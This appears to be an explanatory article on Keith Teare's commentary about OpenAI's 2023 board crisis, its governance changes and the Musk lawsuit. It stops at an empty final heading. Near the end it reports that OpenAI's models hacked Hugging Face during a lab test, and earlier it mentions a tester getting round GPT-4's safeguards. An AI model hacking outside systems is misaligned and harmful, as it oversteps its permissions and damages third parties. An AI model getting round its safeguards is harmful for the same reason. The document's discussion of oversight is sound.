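# Keith Teare on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman

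## The firing and return of Sam Altman, and who Keith Teare is

Keith Teare is a British-born entrepreneur and investor who writes That Was The Week, a weekly newsletter on technology and startups. He also discusses each week's news with the writer Andrew Keen on Keen's podcast, Keen On. In late November 2023 they discussed the crisis at OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's board of directors had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board. Those four directors answered to no investor, although the company was worth as much as $90 billion.

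### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an account of the crisis in the technology newsletter Platformer, they had considered a government project but thought it unworkable. They also rejected a venture-funded startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

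The founders had set out to raise $1 billion, but by 2019 they could see that this would fall far short. When it announced its new structure, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping the mission first. So it created a second company under the nonprofit and called the arrangement "capped-profit."

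Investors and employees could hold stakes in the subsidiary, but OpenAI capped their returns at a level it negotiated with each investor in advance. For the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." OpenAI warned of this in big purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

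Microsoft invested on these terms, starting with $1 billion and reaching more than $13 billion by 2024 without ever getting a seat on the nonprofit board, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Its board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally," the governance scholar Karen Brenner told the Fortune reporter Paolo Confino. Investors did have some leverage, according to Confino (2023) in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. They might hold back future funding, depending on their contracts, and Microsoft could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on. The board also turned out to lack the support of OpenAI's staff.

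OpenAI has since replaced the capped-profit arrangement, in October 2025, with the one described in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The six directors

By November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members.

| Director | Position | Part in the removal | On the board after the settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Dismissed | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | Did not know of the meeting | No |
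| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | In favor | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | In favor | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | In favor | No |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | In favor | No |

In its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) listed Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only remaining directors. Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* also says four directors fired Altman. Four were enough because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

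Four votes were enough only because the board had shrunk. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March 2023, and the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had also left. On a board of nine, four votes would have been one short. Hoffman's departure also affected the board's balance. Platformer judged that the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, and that by the time of the firing it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side.

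Two of the four who voted for removal, Toner and McCauley, had documented ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Both had worked in the movement, and Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, one of its main grant makers. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks, including those from AI. According to Platformer, the movement's donors were early funders of research into the long-term consequences of AI because they feared that progress would compound and produce a superintelligence before anyone had prepared for it. The association was awkward in 2023 because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the best-known effective altruists, had defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX out of billions of dollars.

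Platformer reports no such tie for D'Angelo or Sutskever. Confino, citing The New York Times, wrote that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing the technology to market too quickly without weighing the risks, but plenty of AI researchers worry about safety without belonging to effective altruism. Toner and McCauley had two votes and could not have removed anybody without Sutskever and D'Angelo.

### From the firing to the reinstatement

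The board announced Altman's firing around noon in California on Friday 17 November. Altman learned of it on a video call minutes beforehand, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard one minute before the public did. The directors wrote in their statement that, after a "deliberative review process," they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work, but they gave no example. They restated OpenAI's mission and said new leadership was necessary, but did not accuse Altman of neglecting safety.

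Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

Over the weekend employees and investors wanted to know what Altman had done, but the answers conflicted. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone. Some employees took this to mean that the directors thought the company was moving too fast. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap had no vote on the board, so his account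 was secondhand. People who did vote gave fuller testimony much later, some of it in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported evidence from Toner and McCauley at the trial, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported evidence from Sutskever.

On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, who had been chief executive for two days, was pushing to rehire them. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the third chief executive in three days. Shear posted that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety and that its reasoning was "completely different from that," but he did not say what the reasoning was.

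Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research division at Microsoft, and on Monday evening he said that anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI was welcome too. This changed the bargaining, because OpenAI's staff could now leave together and continue much the same work at a company that already supplied their computing power. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter."

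On the same Monday, staff circulated a letter whose signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Counts from earlier in the day are slightly lower, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but no one has suggested a substantially lower figure. The signatories also alleged that when executives urged the directors to step down, the directors replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. This was not an absurd reading of the charter, since the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to the firm. But it did not win over the employees,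 many of whom held equity and had an interest in a planned share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, that the firing had put in doubt.

Sutskever signed too. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote on X, promising to do all he could to reunite the company. After he switched sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out through most of Tuesday. Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

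On 22 November OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return, in a notice that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. He was formally reinstated a week later, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. In their messages to staff, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and the board's legal powers were unchanged.

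### Keith Teare

Teare has spent his career starting and funding internet companies. He co-founded EasyNet and was its chief technology officer. The company began in 1994 as one of the first internet service providers in Europe, according to VoiceAmerica's *Keith Teare*, a biography from an online radio network. He then founded and ran RealNames in Palo Alto, which let people type an ordinary word, in any of several languages, into the browser's address bar instead of a full web address. The service relied on Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, and the company closed in 2002 after Microsoft ended the partnership. Teare had therefore run a company that needed Microsoft's cooperation to survive two decades before the OpenAI crisis.

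The extent of his role at the technology news site TechCrunch is disputed. Michael Arrington started the site in 2005, when he and Teare were partners in Archimedes Ventures. In 2018 Arrington accused Teare of overstating his role. Teare answered that he had never presented himself as a founder of TechCrunch but had supported it early on. He has also written for the site, and he later chaired Accelerated Digital Ventures, a British company that invests in startups, according to Open to Debate's *Keith Teare*.

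Since then his main business has been SignalRank, where he is founder and chief executive. SignalRank uses a statistical model to pick startups raising a Series B, usually the second large round of venture funding, and combines its stakes in them into an index that outside investors can buy into. In May 2025, Hodgkinson and Teare marked two years of the index and 35 investments in the firm's newsletter, *SignalRank Update*. The index therefore started about six months before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

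Teare is a venture investor who earns his living from the growth of private technology companies, several of them in AI. PropInsider (2025) names four holdings in the index: Together AI, Saronic, Mercor and Chainguard. OpenAI is not among them, but the four are only part of the portfolio. By 2023 OpenAI was also far too large to be raising a Series B. Teare's work still matters when reading his views, because the crisis set a nonprofit board against people who had invested in the company beneath it, and he is an investor himself.

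*That Was The Week* combines links to other people's articles with an editorial by Teare. Reletter's *That Was The Week*, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists 628 issues and describes a weekly publication with a video and a podcast for paying subscribers. In a forty-minute *That Was The Week* episode from November 2025, Teare covered Google's chips, Chinese open models, copyright and the concentration of venture capital. The episode's summary presents the AI boom as a new industrial stack rather than a software bubble.

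Teare's conversations with Keen cover the same weekly material, but with a less sympathetic host. Keen made his name with books critical of the internet industry, including *The Cult of the Amateur* and *The Internet Is Not the Answer*. Teare was enthusiastic about AI on the show before the crisis. In Keen On America's *Episode 1762*, according to its listing, he acknowledged that AI might be the most important development in technology since the internet. He and Keen discussed Altman's firing in *Episode 1866*, released on 24 November 2023, two days after the deal to bring Altman back. The show billed the episode as Teare on "the capitalism versus anti-capitalist fight" that the affair had triggered.

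## How Teare explained the board's decision, and what later evidence shows

Keen On America advertised its 24 November episode with a single sentence, which described a fight "triggered by" the affair at OpenAI. That wording makes the fight a consequence of the firing and not necessarily its cause. Teare may have been talking about the argument among investors and founders after Altman was fired. Or he may have meant that the directors fired Altman because they were hostile to capitalism, which is a much stronger claim.

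The show wrote the sentence and didn't quote him, so we can't tell from it which he meant. We also can't tell which directors he blamed, what role he thought effective altruism played, or whether he took the charge about Altman's candor seriously. Answering those questions would require the recording or his newsletter. The episode also came out after the deal for Altman's return, so at best it records Teare's view once he knew the outcome.

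On 10 November, a week before the firing, the show presented Teare as celebrating the end of the pre-AI age. He was blunter in a much later episode, *Just Say It Out Loud*, where he told Keen that "AI is not dangerous." By Keen's account, Teare thinks the only danger is the belief in danger. Someone with that view would have little patience for a board that fired a chief executive out of fear of AI, but the remark doesn't show what he thought of Toner or Sutskever in 2023.

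The contrast may have been Keen's own. Soon after Altman's return, he wrote *OpenAI’s dual personality disorder* for Engelsberg Ideas, explaining the crisis as a clash between Silicon Valley's "hyper-capitalism" and its technological idealism. He argued that OpenAI's founders never agreed on what benefiting humanity meant. Musk stood for self-interest and Sutskever for altruism, with Altman and Brockman somewhere between them. In Keen's account, the company then took Microsoft's money in 2019 by putting two incompatible organizations under one idealistic board, a nonprofit meant to protect the world from AI and a business meant to use AI to transform it. Keen thought the crisis looked inevitable in retrospect, and he wrote that the directors had acted to protect humanity.

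Keen's essay does not mention Teare, and it calls the directors idealists, which is kinder than "anti-capitalist." The harsher word may therefore have been Teare's, though a one-line advertisement is weak evidence for that. Keen also oversimplifies in places. He treats the whole board as Sutskever's faction and the new board as controlled by "accels," people who want AI to move faster, even though D'Angelo voted to remove Altman and then kept his seat.

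### Armstrong, Khosla and Ord

Others in the technology industry had suggested the same explanation before Teare's episode came out. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup," the board had burned $80 billion of value and "destroyed a shining star of American capitalism." ("Decel" is short for decelerationist, an insult for people who want to slow AI down.) Roberts (2023) quoted the post in Fortune on 20 November and cautioned that the full story was complicated and still unfolding. Armstrong was right to make his claim conditional, because the directors had not explained their decision.

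Writing in The Information during the crisis, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed the decision unconditionally on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and its misapplication. He said the decision could have set back the benefits of AI for the whole world. Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI and stood to lose a lot of money if the staff left for Microsoft.

"On paper, the board had the power," Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, told DailyAI, adding that Altman himself had presented it that way. Ord thought that in practice much of the power lay with Altman, the employees and Microsoft. Khosla's point depends on the directors having fired Altman because of their beliefs about AI, but Ord's holds whatever their motives were.

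### Distrust of Altman

Early reporting gave Khosla some support. Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, recommended an article by the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel that he thought strongly supported the theory that the firing came from deep disagreements at OpenAI over speed to market and commercialization versus safety research and caution.

Toner rejected this when she resigned at the end of the month. She said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company," and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* later quoted her words about supervision. She had an obvious reason to say so, since critics had spent two weeks blaming her movement for nearly wrecking the company. But people with no known tie to effective altruism had similar complaints. In a December 2023 Washington Post article, which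 the essayist Gwern lists in a bibliography, Nitasha Tiku reported that senior employees' complaints about Altman's conduct had been a major factor in the decision.

Sutskever described his own complaints under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until Altman's friends were no longer a majority of the board. That happened in 2023, after departures from the board.

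This is strong evidence of what moved Sutskever, whose vote the others needed, but weaker evidence that Altman did everything the memo alleged. Sutskever conceded that he had relied heavily on Murati and had not checked some of the incidents with the people involved. He said the experience taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. He also said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

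Sutskever was under great pressure when he changed sides on 20 November, so the change may not have been a retraction. Read reports in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* that Brockman's wife, Anna, had begged him at the office the night before to change his mind. In his public apology, he regretted the harm to OpenAI but did not say whether Altman had been honest.

Toner gave her fullest account on a podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. The directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Altman had also not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that his ownership was temporary and that he had no financial stake in the fund.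 Even if that is true, the directors were supposed to police conflicts of interest, and they could hardly do that without knowing what Altman owned.

### Where distrust and safety overlap

None of those complaints requires any particular belief about the dangers of AI, but others do concern safety. Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

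Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gives an example in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed releases. In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In a later case, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new version of the model did not need the joint board's review. She asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

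The dispute is about both safety and honesty, and the two are hard to separate because the directors did not build or test models themselves. They had to judge whether the company was keeping to its mission, and they depended on what the chief executive told them. At the trial in 2026, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy because there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety, according to the live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She also described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. When tests are that unsettled, a director has little to rely on except what the people running them say.

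The directors also did not always keep themselves informed. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, was alarmed by how easily he could get it to misbehave and took his concerns to the board. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz says the board did not know about the ways around the model's safeguards and had not tried the model. (His answer to the title's question is "I don't think so.") His account fits Toner's complaint that management kept information from the board, but it also suggests that the directors could have asked for access and had not.

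Hao later reported that Sutskever made this connection himself, telling directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI." His wording shows concern about the risks of AGI, but his objection was to Altman and would apply however fast AGI was developed.

This is also consistent with Shear's statement that the board did not fire Altman over a specific disagreement on safety. Shear could be right even if the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them about safety.

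### The part played by effective altruism

Effective altruism had caused friction at OpenAI before the firing. Many people in the company's safety group were early adherents, and Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud in early November 2023 made the connection more awkward. The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI's leaders were discussing how to distance the company further from the movement, in a Slack channel that included Sutskever.

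Toner was the focus of this worry. In October she had co-written an academic paper that praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, for holding back its chatbot, Claude. The paper contrasted this with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have spurred. Altman told her that the paper had harmed OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review also described the tension between them. According to Hagey, Altman then tried to get Toner off the board and told Sutskever that McCauley thought she should obviously go, which McCauley had not said. When the directors compared notes, they took this as further evidence that Altman was misleading them.

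A quarrel that began with a paper on AI safety helped bring about Altman's firing, but through what he allegedly said about a colleague. The effective altruism movement's influence is clearest in who sat on the board and what worried them. Keen On America's summary of a later interview with an author on Altman gave the movement a larger role, describing tensions between a safety-focused "effective altruism" faction and Altman's more commercial approach. That description fits Toner and McCauley reasonably well, but no evidence has appeared linking Sutskever or D'Angelo to the movement.

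The bad feeling toward effective altruism was still there in March 2024, when OpenAI named new directors. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called it a "really bad sign" that people who did good work at OpenAI seemed to dislike the movement so much.

### What OpenAI and Altman have answered

OpenAI's main answer is the investigation that Altman had accepted as part of the deal. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The lawyers also criticized the directors for hurrying, giving key stakeholders no notice, and neither making a full inquiry nor letting Altman respond. The forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board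 of directors* quotes this passage.

WilmerHale found that the board's decision came from a breakdown in trust with Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This is evidence against the view that the directors fired Altman to slow AI down, although their successors commissioned the inquiry. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not require his dismissal, but that does not establish what the conduct was, so it does not clear him of misleading the board. The short summary of the inquiry also does not show how WilmerHale classed complaints like the one about the safety approvals.

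Altman got his board seat back on the same day. He apologized only for how he had acted when he believed a former director was harming OpenAI, saying he should have handled it "with more grace and care." He did not name Toner, but the description fits her. In December 2023, he had told the comedian Trevor Noah that he was still a little in shock and that the lessons of the experience had been important despite their "painful cost" (Mollman, 2023).

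In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied there for the new board. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events, cited WilmerHale to dispute that a safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman, and said they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, found the reply deeply misleading, and in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* he took it as proof of where the new board's loyalties lay. Taylor and Summers could vouch for how Altman had treated them over six months, but they had not been on the board during the years Toner was describing.

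The New Yorker returned to the question on 6 April 2026 with a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The show notes for Conspirituality's *AI’s Cultish Leader* give its title as "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The newsletter essay *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself* called it the most detailed public accounting yet of Altman and OpenAI, and noted that the reporters had seen previously undisclosed material. But their reporting on the firing mostly confirmed what was known. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the affair from the start, wrote in *OpenAI #16* that their account was consistent with his own and added only a handful of meaningful new details.

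One of those details is Altman's role in the fight for his return. Altman says he was ready to accept the firing until others fought back and drew him in. Farrow and Marantz describe him flying home to San Francisco the same day and setting up "a sort of government-in-exile" at his house. If they are right, Ord had good reason to include Altman personally among the real centers of power.

### Were the directors against capitalism?

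The directors' choices over that weekend are hard to reconcile with an anti-capitalist motive, if that is what Teare meant. They replaced Altman first with Murati, who had helped turn OpenAI's research into products, and then with Shear, who had built a startup and sold it to Amazon. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, itself a private company with billions of dollars from investors. Reuters reported at the time that the board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined. In his deposition, Sutskever was unsure which side had approached the other first, but he testified that he had been very unhappy with the idea and that Toner had been the most supportive. People opposed to capitalism would not ordinarily try to hand their company to a venture-backed competitor, so the directors may instead have trusted Anthropic's leaders more than Altman.

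The best evidence for Teare's view is the remark, reported in the staff letter, that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the exchange took place and attributed the remark to Toner. A director who says this is willing to see investors lose everything, but those investors had agreed in advance that the mission came first.

The phrase better describes the quarrel that followed. Armstrong was defending American capitalism, and Khosla treated the directors' beliefs as a threat to progress. Keen wrote that everyone in Silicon Valley had become either an "accel" or a "decel." People chose sides within days, before Sutskever's memo or Toner's account of the safety approvals was public.

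## Teare on nonprofit control and on Altman since the reinstatement

Teare has talked about OpenAI on Keen's show many times since December 2023, mostly about its products, its valuation and who will share in the wealth from AI. He has said little about who should control the company. No comment from him has surfaced on the directors who joined in March 2024, the merits of Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's reversal in May 2025, its conversion that October or the verdict in 2026. The best evidence of his view on control is what he said about companies in general in mid-2026, and most of that comes from Keen's episode notes.

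### A bigger board and a lawsuit

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI added three outside directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. Altman also rejoined the board, bringing it to seven members. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman about a week earlier. He said they had breached a contract by putting profit ahead of the public good, according to GZERO Media's *Musk takes OpenAI to court*. He dropped that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

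Keen On advertised Teare's episode in early March by saying that Musk and Altman had "declared war over OpenAI." It called Teare "Silicon Valley's most cheerful optimist" and said he believed that history was moving away from government power. The advertisement did not connect that belief to OpenAI, and a nonprofit board is not part of the government.

His own writing from May 2024 is more useful. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o, a model that could see, hear and speak, and Sutskever had left the company the same week. In *Eyes, Ears, Hands, and Mouth* (2024), Teare agreed with the technology writer Om Malik that OpenAI was succeeding because it had a "stellar" product. He quoted Altman as saying that putting capable AI in people's hands for free was a key part of the company's mission. Teare added that revenue from business customers made this possible, and called it "a very big step forward."

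On this account, revenue supports the mission by paying for it. OpenAI had set up its nonprofit board for cases where the two conflict. Teare also chose Altman's post about Sutskever's departure as the newsletter's X post of the week, but he warns new readers that his selections often include things he entirely disagrees with.

### OpenAI tries to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control and give Altman equity. Murati resigned at about the same time (LessWrong, *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity*). A week later OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to a New York Times report quoted by Tsai (2024) in *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company*, the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. This gave the investors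 strong leverage over OpenAI's governance, even though they had no votes on the board.

Teare wrote an editorial that October about OpenAI's trillion-dollar opportunity. According to Keen On America, he thought the company had replaced Google as the motor of American economic innovation. The show's notes for another episode that autumn described the prospect of one AI company controlling the whole technology "stack" as daunting, without making clear whether the worry was Teare's or Keen's.

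In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which the nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control. It dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is based and incorporated.

Keen discussed the reversal the next day with Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, in a Keen On America interview. She thought the attorneys general had "put the nail in the coffin," after a public campaign that included billboards. She also said investors disliked nonprofit control because they had watched helplessly when the board fired Altman and wanted a say over their money. SoftBank had made $30 billion of its investment conditional on the conversion, although Altman said SoftBank would still pay.

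About a month later, Teare told Keen that the real question about AI was distribution. According to Keen's summary in *Everything Is Possible, Nothing Is Inevitable*, Teare said AI could lead to a world where a few people own everything or one where everyone prospers, and that private companies like OpenAI and Google owned the technology at the time. Grouping OpenAI with Google suggests that Teare did not think the nonprofit made much difference, though the wording is Keen's. The capped-profit arrangement had been one attempt to deal with the distribution problem.

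### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm dropped the caps and became a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received equity that OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion, about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft had about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI has raised more money since then, so those percentages will have changed.

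The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. People at OpenAI therefore still have the formal power to stop a profitable product.

It is unclear whether they would use it. The two boards have nearly identical members, so most of the Foundation's directors are supervising themselves. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the conversion, discussed the committee's powers in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview that also covered this overlap. He thought the outcome was much better than the December 2024 plan, but in some sense a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI had promised in 2015.

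An earlier critique, *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, warned that the directors' legal duty might shift from putting the mission first to balancing it against profit. The final terms meet that objection on safety and security. On other subjects, such as pricing or how widely to share the benefits of AI, the corporation's directors can still balance the mission against profit.

The nonprofit may also have given up a lot of money. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that it had held most of OpenAI's future profits before the conversion. He put its loss at more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones. The size of the loss depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes, because the old right to returns above the caps was worth most if the company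 grew enormously. Teare expects it to, and speculated in an undated episode of Keen On America that OpenAI would soon be worth $10 trillion. If he is right, Mowshowitz's estimate could be far too low.

### Musk v. Altman

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, and the court to remove both men and unwind past transactions where necessary. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said shortly before the trial that any money should go to OpenAI's charity and not to him.

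Altman rejected the accusation that he had tried to "steal a charity." He testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The nine jurors never decided who was right about that, because they found on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict left OpenAI's structure unchanged and removed an obstacle to the company going public.

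Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. The reporter Mike Isaac told Amanpour and Company, a PBS interview program, that an appeal could technically succeed. The judge was more doubtful, because the timing was a question of fact and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings.

Teare recorded an episode with Keen that May about AI and the future of work. The reading list for Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* includes articles on media panic and job losses but none on the trial.

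### Who could stop a profitable product?

The argument for nonprofit control is that directors whom investors can replace will find it hard to delay a model that is ready to sell, even if the safety staff want six more months. The investors bear the cost of the delay, while much of the danger falls on other people. Hagey's account supports this argument, since the investors it describes objected after 2023 to the feature that had let the board act against their interests.

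Altman didn't answer this argument in his testimony. He may be right that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, but it had one from 2019 onward with the nonprofit in charge. Hagey expected fundraising to become harder once the nonprofit kept control. Yet by the spring of 2026 OpenAI had recently raised more money than any company ever, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Investors had got rid of the profit caps by then, so the fundraising doesn't isolate the effect of nonprofit control, but that control clearly did not stop them from investing.

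The better argument against relying on a nonprofit comes from Ord's observation that much of the real power in 2023 lay outside the board. A board's legal right to stop a product is much less useful if exercising that right would cause most employees to leave.

Teare has not made that argument in any known comment. He gave Keen a more basic objection at the end of May 2026, in Keen On America's *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot*: "I don't look to companies to be moral guides." He wanted them to grow fast and make a profit, and said "there's nothing more to it." They were discussing Eric Ries's book *Incorruptible*, which argues that great companies last by choosing a higher moral purpose, as the clothing company Patagonia has. Teare said that kind of capitalism would make him "throw up." He thought Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, should care about the future as an individual,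 but that Google's job was to make money.

Applied to OpenAI, this would leave little room for a board that puts a mission before profit, though that is an inference, since his examples were Patagonia and Google. Directors could still stop some products. An ordinary board might withdraw one that could bring ruinous lawsuits, but it has much less reason to act when the harm would fall on outsiders who could never sue.

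Teare thinks moral guidance is the job of politics, though he finds politics "massively disappointing," in the words of the show's notes. A week later he told Keen that AI was "successful capitalism" alongside "unsuccessful government." He proposed an "Institute of the Future," where people as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk would work out a plan for AI to benefit society (Keen, 2026, *D-Day for AI?*). His model was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, so he evidently doesn't object to nonprofits as such. But his institute would make plans for the whole industry, and Keen's description doesn't mention any power to stop a company from releasing a model.

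In July 2026, Teare came closest to answering the case for outside restraint. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a lab test. According to Keen in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, Teare argued that OpenAI had caught, stopped and reported the hack faster than any regulator could. His point about speed is reasonable, because OpenAI's staff can see what their models are doing and a government agency usually can't.

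It is weaker as a point about restraint, because OpenAI gave up little revenue by stopping a test that had gone wrong. The hard case is a product that customers already pay for. And Teare was arguing against state regulators, whereas a nonprofit board inside the company could get the same information as quickly as management, if management passed it on.

In the same episode, he proposed a "human wealth fund" modeled on Norway's, which invests the country's oil money for its citizens. He preferred this to nationalization. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could in principle vote those shares, but Keen presents it as Teare's answer to inequality. It would spread the profits from a dangerous product more widely, but it would not make companies less likely to sell that product.

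### His judgment of Altman

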